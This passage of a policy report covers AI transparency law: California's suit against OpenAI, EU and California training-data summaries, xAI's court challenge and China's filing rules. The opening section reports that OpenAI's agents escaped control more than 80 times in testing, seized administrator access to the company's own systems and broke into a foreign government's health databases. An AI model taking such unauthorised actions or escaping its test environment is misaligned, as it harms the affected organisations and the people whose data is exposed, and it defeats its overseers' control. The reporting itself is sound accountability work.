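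According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua and Radar Digital report that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, more than 50 were known only to the company and, eventually, the state.

Radar Digital cautions that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack on someone else's systems, and some of the 80 cases may have been brief and harmless. No figure is available for how many tests OpenAI ran, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often control fails. As with carmakers' crash reports, a lower count at Anthropic or Google might mean only that they had searched their records less thoroughly.

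The gap between 80 and 27 shows how much information about control failures the existing rules allow a developer to keep to itself. It does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. Most losses of control during testing will hurt nobody, so they fall outside California's definition, and outside the EU's unless they cause one of the listed harms.

The complaint also describes several attacks in general terms. It says that swarms of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. It also says that OpenAI's agents attacked, or gained unauthorised access to, foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but its introduction does not name the government. If the databases belonged to an EU country, the case for treating that incident as reportable under the AI Act would be stronger than for the one at Hugging Face,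 because health records are especially sensitive personal data.

### The laws behind the lawsuit

The complaint is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Its title page cites both laws but not SB 53. If state officials were right that the intrusion fell below SB 53's threshold, Bonta would have struggled to penalise OpenAI under that law for failing to report it.

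His case is instead based largely on OpenAI's public statements. The company had said that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that this was misleading because OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards for its experiments and tested the models in an environment they could break out of. In his nuisance claim, he also alleges that such tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

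Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court found 80 violations and penalised both defendants for each one, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

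The two sides disagree about how much the state learned from its subpoena. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI supplied some publicly available material, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state therefore obtained a count of the incidents but little of the detail needed to determine what caused them or whether they shared a cause.

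OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the Hugging Face intrusion, and pointed to its technical report, the independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework. He also objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic's incidents partly support that objection, but the objection does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

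The lawsuit could also affect how willing other developers are to disclose incidents. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and that number now appears near the front of a complaint against it. California law does not protect companies from having their disclosures used this way. A rival deciding how thoroughly to search its logs, or how much to disclose voluntarily, might reasonably conclude that it is safer to find and report fewer incidents. But Bonta mainly objects to assurances he considers false and answers he considers evasive, so a rival could equally conclude that it is safer to be more open from the start.

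### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the company's LinkedIn post of August 21, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked a computer or read confidential data. It also called for tighter security rules at every stage of development.

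OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports two less generous explanations for its support of regulation. That support could improve the company's standing with officials and investors after its models hacked another business, and it could hold back competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and computing power and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb such costs, while their competitors may not.

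The suspicion is fair, given OpenAI's change of position, but the proposal could hurt only a limited number of competitors. SB 53 applies only to companies that train models with enormous amounts of computing power, so most AI start-ups would not face the new requirements. Smaller frontier developers would be most at risk, because they pay for that computing power without OpenAI's revenue. Legislators could reduce their burden by applying the monitoring rule only to developers above the law's existing $500 million revenue threshold.

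Whatever OpenAI's motive, its proposal addresses a real failure, since Hugging Face had to tell the company what its own agents were doing. Better monitoring during tests should let a developer notice such an intrusion sooner, and perhaps stop it. But unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a similar intrusion within minutes and still not have to report it to California.

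## The European Union's public summary of training data

The AI Act also requires developers to disclose what they trained their models on. This duty covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, whereas the duty to report serious incidents covers only the most capable ones. The disclosure is meant mainly to help copyright holders find out whether a developer has used their books, articles, photographs or music.

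### A public summary and a confidential file

Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed. For example, a developer might list its main data collections and describe the rest in prose.

Article 53(1)(a) also requires the developer to keep a second, much fuller document and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this document must explain where the data came from, how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered them, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The authorities must keep it confidential. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on pirated copies of her books therefore has to rely on the public summary, even if the confidential document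 contains the answer.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the fuller document unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

### The template, field by field

Developers must write the summary using a template that the European Commission published on July 24, 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what each field must contain.

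| Field | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Types and sizes | Whether it used text, images, audio or video, and a size range for each |
| Public datasets | The name of every large dataset, with a link, and a description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
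| Scraped websites | Its crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and the top domain names |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data |
| Other sources | For example, scanned documents or examples written by hired experts |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content |

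The size ranges are so wide that one developer could use thousands of times as much text as another and select the same range. For text, the options are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every text dataset above 150 billion tokens. It could describe a dataset of 100 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels, in general terms.

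The most contested field concerns scraping, in which a program called a crawler visits websites and copies their contents. The developer must list the top 10% of the domain names (such as example.com) that it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A small company that scraped 10,000 domains would list 500 of them, and one that scraped a million would list 1,000.

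MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. The wording most naturally means a tenth of the domain names, but a developer might prefer to read it as the domain names that supplied a tenth of the content, which could be a far shorter list.

The summary covers every stage of training but leaves out documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added.

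Developers must publish the summary by the day they place a model on the EU market. As with incident reports, the requirement applies from August 2, 2025, for new models and from August 2, 2027, for older ones. Developers of older models may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably find the information. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

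### How the template treats trade secrets

The Commission requires the most detail about public datasets and very little about licensed data. Its reasoning is that the rights holders of licensed data are parties to the contracts. That reasoning is weaker when an agency licenses the work of thousands of photographers, some of whom may not know about the deal.

Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, which is probably what a rival would most like to know. They also do not have to list individual works, because the Commission considers that such a list would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires.

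### What the owner of a small website can learn

Suppose Marta runs a website with 300 recipes and her own photographs. A large developer has scraped 2 million domains and must list the 200,000 from which it took the most content. Marta's site ranks 900,000th, so it does not appear. The developer copied all her recipes, but she cannot tell from the list whether it scraped her site.

If her site did appear, she would know that the developer had used something from it, but not which pages or whether it had used the photographs. If she published her recipes on a blogging platform instead of her own domain, the list might show only the platform's name.

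Her recipes could also have reached the developer through Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that a non-profit collects. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the developer does not have to list the domains inside it. Marta can search the archive's index for her site, but she needs to know which edition the developer used. Even then, the developer may have filtered out her pages before training.

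The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that the summary does not list, but developers are free to refuse. A rights holder could then go to court, though they may struggle to bring a case without evidence that the developer copied their work.

The crawler's name is more useful to her because she can use a file called robots.txt to tell that crawler to stay away. EU copyright law lets developers copy publicly available works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and robots.txt is one way to reserve it. But the instruction doesn't affect models already trained on her recipes.

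### Two published summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examined five summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and gave the highest marks to the one for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The developers had filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. The section on public datasets got full marks, which means a rights holder could use it to find and search the datasets. The summary lost a few points, partly for irrelevant detail.

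The scores suggest that Apertus's developers answered "no" to the questions on scraping, private datasets and user data. A developer with no secret contracts or crawling methods to protect can more easily give complete answers.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model trained on far more kinds of data.

| Field | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
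|---|---|---|
| Sizes | The top range for text, images, audio and video | Exact amounts, which are optional |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl | Which editions, and the names of any other datasets |
| Licensed and private data | It has partnerships with third parties and other private data | The partners' names, which are mostly optional |
| Scraped websites | Its crawler is GPTBot, and the sites include research archives, government sites and document-sharing services | The domain names |
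| User data | It may use conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some | The names of the specialised models that generated the rest |
| Processing | GPTBot follows robots.txt, and OpenAI consults an American list of piracy sites | Which methods it used to remove illegal content |

The most serious omission is the list of domain names, because the template requires one and OpenAI gave only categories. A newspaper cannot tell from a category like "community and general-interest sites" whether OpenAI scraped its site.

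OpenAI dates its scraped data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so somebody else presumably collected the earliest material. When asked whether it had licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked a box marked "Other", which is not in the Commission's template, instead of "yes" or "no". It wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to material such as archives.

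OpenAI did name its crawler and the main models behind its synthetic data, and it dated the summary for GPT-6 Astra a day before the model went on the EU market. It had been much slower with earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

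### How many developers comply

Google and Mistral were also late with their summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying the models.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Looking more widely, they found four summaries from smaller organisations, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout.

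They graded these five against 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had given its name or linked to a dataset. One person scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and another checked the scores. They then averaged the scores, weighted by importance, into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

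Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model received the lowest grade. Asked about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grade is a little harsh, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in 2024 and did not have to publish a summary until 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to be one.

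Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on August 7 average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most had named Common Crawl but not the edition they used, and some, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers.

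A later tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them for usefulness, giving 11 an A or B and 27 a D or worse. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
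| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but could not find one for. Google made 14 of them. This figure is less certain than the grades, because Google publishes summaries for whole families of models, and the lab and Google may disagree about which models a summary covers. The summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI lists its own on *EU AI Act*, a general help page that also covers subjects such as prohibited uses of AI.

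The grades involve some judgement. The researchers chose the weights, counted optional fields as compulsory, and did not test the criteria with rights holders. A good grade also does not mean a developer has revealed much. Bria AI, which says it trains its image models only on licensed data, got an A for the usefulness of one summary in the January study, partly because the template requires so little about licensed data. The finding about missing domain names, however, does not depend on the weights.

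Enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries more than their quality. In early August the lab knew of only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax. Its later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but their usefulness grades range from C to D.

### Too vague or too revealing

Creators' groups objected to the template as soon as it appeared. The European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly asked for more detail, joined the media and creative industries in criticizing it, in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*. The digital rights group Open Future was less critical in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, since the Commission had adopted the group's way of classifying data sources. But Open Future had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and the Commission accepted broad ranges.

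Developers have resisted disclosure. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* noted that developers were becoming more reluctant to disclose it. A list of domains could help rivals find good data and help publishers identify which developers to sue.

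The Commission told both sides that it had required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and had left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets. This compromise is reasonable in principle. A rival would learn fairly little about how a developer combined its sources from a list of 200,000 domain names that didn't show how much data came from each, but thousands of publishers would learn that the developer had used their sites. Developers have withheld the domain names, so nobody has yet been able to test whether the compromise works.

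More detail would not satisfy every critic. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what is in a dataset does not explain why the developer chose it or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers do not say how their crawlers select pages, for instance, and research suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Orr's criticism applies less to the confidential file, in which developers must explain how they selected their data, but only the authorities can read it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, add that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which kinds of disclosure work, such as nutrition labels on food.

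### What the AI Office has done about missing summaries

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and seek a fine up to the same maximum as for an unreported incident. It will not check whether a developer used a particular book or photograph, so rights holders have to pursue that themselves.

In its August 2026 information requests, the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

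As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary or publicly ordered a developer to correct one. Virkkunen's remarks concerned developers that had published no summary, so it is unclear whether the AI Office will also pursue those that published one without the domain names. Those cases would be easy to investigate, since anyone can see that the names are missing.

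In May, the Commission also began reviewing whether rights holders have adequate access to information about training data, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). It may propose legislation in early 2027, a few months before summaries for the older models are due.

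## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge to it

California also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but it gives them no template. The law, AB 2013, covers far more companies than the EU's rule and demands less detail. It took effect on January 1, 2026, three days after xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. The case, X.AI v. Bonta, is the main American test so far of whether a state can make an AI developer publish information that the developer considers a trade secret.

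### Who must publish, and what

AB 2013 applies to any generative AI system that the public in California can use, free or paid. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines a developer as anyone who builds such a system or substantially modifies one, for example by fine-tuning it. The law sets no minimum company size, so two people who fine-tuned an existing model to write property listings and put it online would have to publish a summary of the data they used.

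Developers must post the summary on their own websites before each release or substantial update. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, even those that few people still use. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It also does not cover a tool that a hospital builds for its own medical staff, because the law does not count those staff as members of the public.

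Developers must provide "a high-level summary of the datasets", covering at least these topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether any of the data have copyright, trademark or patent protection, or all are in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
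7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer about half of these with a yes or a no. None requires a crawler's name or a list of websites, so the owner of a small website would learn even less from the answers than from an EU summary. The bill's author mainly wanted to help customers "compare competing systems and services", according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

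The law does not define "high-level", and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found no official guidance on how much detail is enough. The law also has no provision on trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out, whereas the Commission designed the EU template partly to protect them.

AB 2013 does not set a penalty. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and California's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI over its runaway agents is based partly on the Unfair Competition Law. California does not appear to have brought a case over a training-data summary yet.

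### What three developers published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the topics one by one. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes much of it and argues that it doesn't meet the law's requirements. According to Popular AI, xAI's California statement names broad groups of sources. The table takes the size and dates of xAI's data from the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which was written for the EU and covers a single model.

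| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data | Public web pages, data from commercial deals, users who opted in, and its own synthetic and other internal data | Public internet data, third-party material and other broad groups |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | "Billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia | In the EU summary: over 10 trillion tokens of text and over 1 billion images |
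| Period of collection | Since about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model, with a reference to each model's technical documentation | In the EU summary: web pages crawled from January 2024 to June 2026 |

Goodwin notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any dataset. Anyone who follows the industry already knew that these companies train on web pages, purchased data and their users' conversations.

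The amounts are so vague that they could mislead. Johnston points out that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and he estimates that Anthropic's "billions" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. "Billions" is not strictly false, since a trillion is a thousand billions. But a customer who compared Anthropic's statement with OpenAI's might conclude, without good reason, that OpenAI had used a thousand times as much data.

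The law requires developers to disclose the period during which anyone collected the data, but OpenAI gave the year in which it began collecting data itself. Its statement does not mention that some of its scraped data go back to 2013, according to OpenAI's EU summary.

Anthropic refers readers to its technical documents for the dates. Johnston did not find them in the one for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's latest public release. He also could not find the dates on which Anthropic first used its datasets, which the law separately requires. Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in its sources, which would be true of any dataset.

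Both companies are just as guarded about copyright, saying their data "may" include protected material. Johnston thinks this understates what Anthropic did, since litigation had exposed its use of pirated books and led to a $1.5 billion settlement. He suspects an AI model wrote Anthropic's statement, because detection software classified all of it as machine-written, but he still calls the statement possibly the best of the three.

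### The lawsuit and the request for an injunction

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published its own limited statement the next day. In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It claims that AB 2013 takes its property without payment, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

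In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it until the case was over. To get one, a company generally has to show that it is likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the fullest account of his order.

xAI did win one preliminary point. California had argued that the company had no standing, meaning that it faced no real injury it could sue over. Bernal disagreed, because xAI had published only a partial statement, plainly wanted to publish no more, and faced a state that would not promise to leave it alone. California was therefore defending the law as modest while keeping open the possibility that xAI's modest statement broke it.

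### When a trade secret is property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given a federal agency research on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The agency could then use the research when assessing rivals' products, and could disclose some of it to the public.

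The justices looked to state law to decide whether the research was a trade secret, then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the research. Federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of such secrets only from 1972 to 1978, so disclosing the research could be a taking only if Monsanto had submitted it in those years.

So xAI has to prove that it has a trade secret and that it could reasonably expect to keep it. That expectation was probably weaker after Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, because xAI then knew it would have to publish a summary to offer Grok to Californians. It has a better argument about datasets it had already chosen by then. California could reply that it never promised xAI secrecy, but Monsanto was giving material to a regulator, while xAI has to publish its summary where competitors can read it.

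Bernal rejected the claim at an earlier stage, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. Under the case law he applied, a company must describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in its field. xAI alleged in its complaint that AI companies' datasets overlap and that the differences between them are commercially important. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned its data in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

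Suppose xAI had bought an archive of engineering manuals that no competitor knew about, and its tests showed that the archive made Grok much better at engineering questions. xAI could have made a more specific claim by telling the judge this in a sealed filing, which keeps the details from the public. The judge could then have asked whether AB 2013 requires xAI to name the archive's owner. The company would have a concrete secret to lose if the law requires the name, but not if a description such as "licensed technical documents" is enough.

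The ruling leaves room for such a claim. Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). He objected to how xAI had argued its case, and the company can still produce better evidence.

### Can California make xAI speak?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. How much a state must prove depends on the kind of speech involved. American courts use three main tests for laws that compel companies to disclose information.

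| Test | Usually applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of ordinary speech | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the Central Hudson case | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it and is no more extensive than necessary |
| The Zauderer test | Purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's product or service | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

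xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It had some support for this in a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Under that decision, PhRMA v. Stolfi, a law that makes a company tell the public something, as opposed to reporting it to the government, generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. AB 2013 requires companies to address the public, so the choice of test depended on whether a training-data summary is commercial speech.

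Bernal concluded that a training-data summary was probably commercial speech, even though it is not an advertisement, the usual example. He based this on the summary's function: it gives people information about a product they may be about to use or buy, and helps them compare it with competing products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

xAI also argued that the law's real purpose was to expose datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". If California had been trying to change what chatbots say by putting pressure on their training data, the law would have looked much less like consumer information. Bernal found that the phrase came from a trade union federation that had lobbied for the bill, not from the statute or any legislator.

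xAI's remaining argument was that no consumer could make a useful judgement about a model from facts about its datasets. Bernal thought this strained credulity. A hospital choosing a chatbot would surely like to know whether the developer had trained it on medical journals or on web forums. The trouble is that none of the three statements would tell the hospital this. xAI's argument works better against what companies have published than against what the law was meant to achieve.

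The speech claim was still xAI's strongest. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, but an injunction requires that success be likely. He did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether AB 2013 demands more disclosure than California needs.

### What "high-level" leaves open

xAI's third claim relies on the constitutional rule that a law must give people fair warning of what it requires. AB 2013 does not define "high-level", "dataset" or "data point", and its twelve topics are only a minimum.

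Because the law is vague, a developer that trained on a million novels of 100,000 tokens each could truthfully report either a million data points or 100 billion. It is also unclear how far a summary may merge datasets. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, but legislators replaced this with the less demanding wording. The firm says a single summary of all the datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose. Readers learn very little if a developer can list its sources without matching them to datasets.

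Bernal was not persuaded on the evidence he had. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and under Ninth Circuit case law a list of requirements can give fair warning without being exhaustive. xAI had also asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else. Bernal accepted that a court might eventually have to answer this, but xAI had not said it offered any such system.

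The same uncertainty affects the takings claim, because whether AB 2013 forces a company to reveal a secret depends on how much detail the law requires.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should have its injunction. Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over, so no court has finally ruled on any of the three claims. In the meantime, developers still have to publish their summaries.

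In its written argument, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The state also says the summaries help people see where a model's biases might come from. This is compatible with Bernal's view that the law informs consumers, but it reintroduces the subject of bias, which he had set aside. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end.

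The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, describes its brief supporting California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give consumers accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could undo transparency laws already in force and discourage new ones.

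Courts could strike down laws that require companies to publish information. The risk to incident reporting seems smaller, because the case law that Bernal followed distinguishes disclosure to the public from disclosure to the government. A court could therefore strike down AB 2013 and leave SB 53's confidential incident reporting in place.

### Does rivals' compliance show that disclosure is harmless?

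Some of the law's defenders argue that xAI has little to fear, since its competitors have published their summaries and continued to operate as before. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that commentators at the Institute for Law & AI have said compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic weakens xAI's trade-secret claim. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) describes a brief that makes a stronger argument, that xAI itself "has already complied with AB 2013 without apparent harm to its business".

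This argument succeeds only if statements this general satisfy the law. If they do, xAI can comply by writing a few vague paragraphs and keep all its secrets. But California has not said that they do, and it would not rule out action against xAI, whose statement Johnston considers about as vague as OpenAI's. If the state later demanded the names of datasets, OpenAI's publishing the phrase "trillions of tokens" without harm would not show how much damage disclosing those names would do.

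xAI's own EU summary is better evidence against it, because it contains more. In it, xAI gave the months when its crawling began and ended. It also disclosed that it had licensed text and images from rights holders, but not audio or video, and that Grok models had generated some of the training data. This sits awkwardly with its claim that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. But a company might accept some harm to stay in a market as large as Europe, and xAI left out the details that competitors would probably want most. It described the websites only by category and named neither its data partners nor any public dataset.

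The thin statements also put California in a difficult position. If it accepts them, xAI has almost no takings claim, but the state will struggle to show that the law directly advances its interest in informing consumers, as intermediate scrutiny requires. If it demands details that would help the hospital choose a chatbot, it can better defend the law against the speech claim, but xAI can more plausibly argue that the law forces it to reveal a trade secret.

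## China's training-data records for the regulator

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must give officials information about its training data before release, and the officials must keep its trade secrets confidential. Developers therefore avoid the problem xAI faces in California, where it must describe its training data publicly and competitors can read the description. China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices what people may say online, and its data rules serve censorship as well as safety.

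### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover tools that an organisation builds only for its own use.

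Under Article 7, companies must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A stricter earlier draft required training data and a model's answers to be "true and accurate" (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), which no company that trains on billions of web pages could guarantee. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) describes the data rules as changing from obligations into guidelines. That description fits the accuracy rule better than the copyright rule, since the final text still forbids infringement outright.

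Article 19 lets inspectors require a company to explain the sources and types of its training data and its rules for labelling that data. The company must also provide any technical help they need. Officials may not leak trade secrets they learn this way, but the Measures give a company no right to withhold trade secrets from them.

Officials punish violations of the Measures under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and the Measures themselves set no fines. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

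### Filing before release

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The regulations do not define these phrases. In practice, the phrases cover all AI services open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

"Filing" sounds like a formality, but Pi and colleagues class it as approval, because a company that fails to complete it may be unable to launch. Some app stores have removed apps that had not complied. A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the process for large models:

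1. The company gets a form from the provincial branch of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents and test accounts.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If it fails, the company revises the documents or the model and applies again.
4. The national CAC repeats the review. If the service passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, it has to start over.

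The company submits a safety assessment report, its labelling rules, the keywords it blocks, its test questions and information on its training data. It also provides test accounts with and without its additional content controls, so officials can see what the model produces on its own.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with the local CAC office but does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

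### What companies must record

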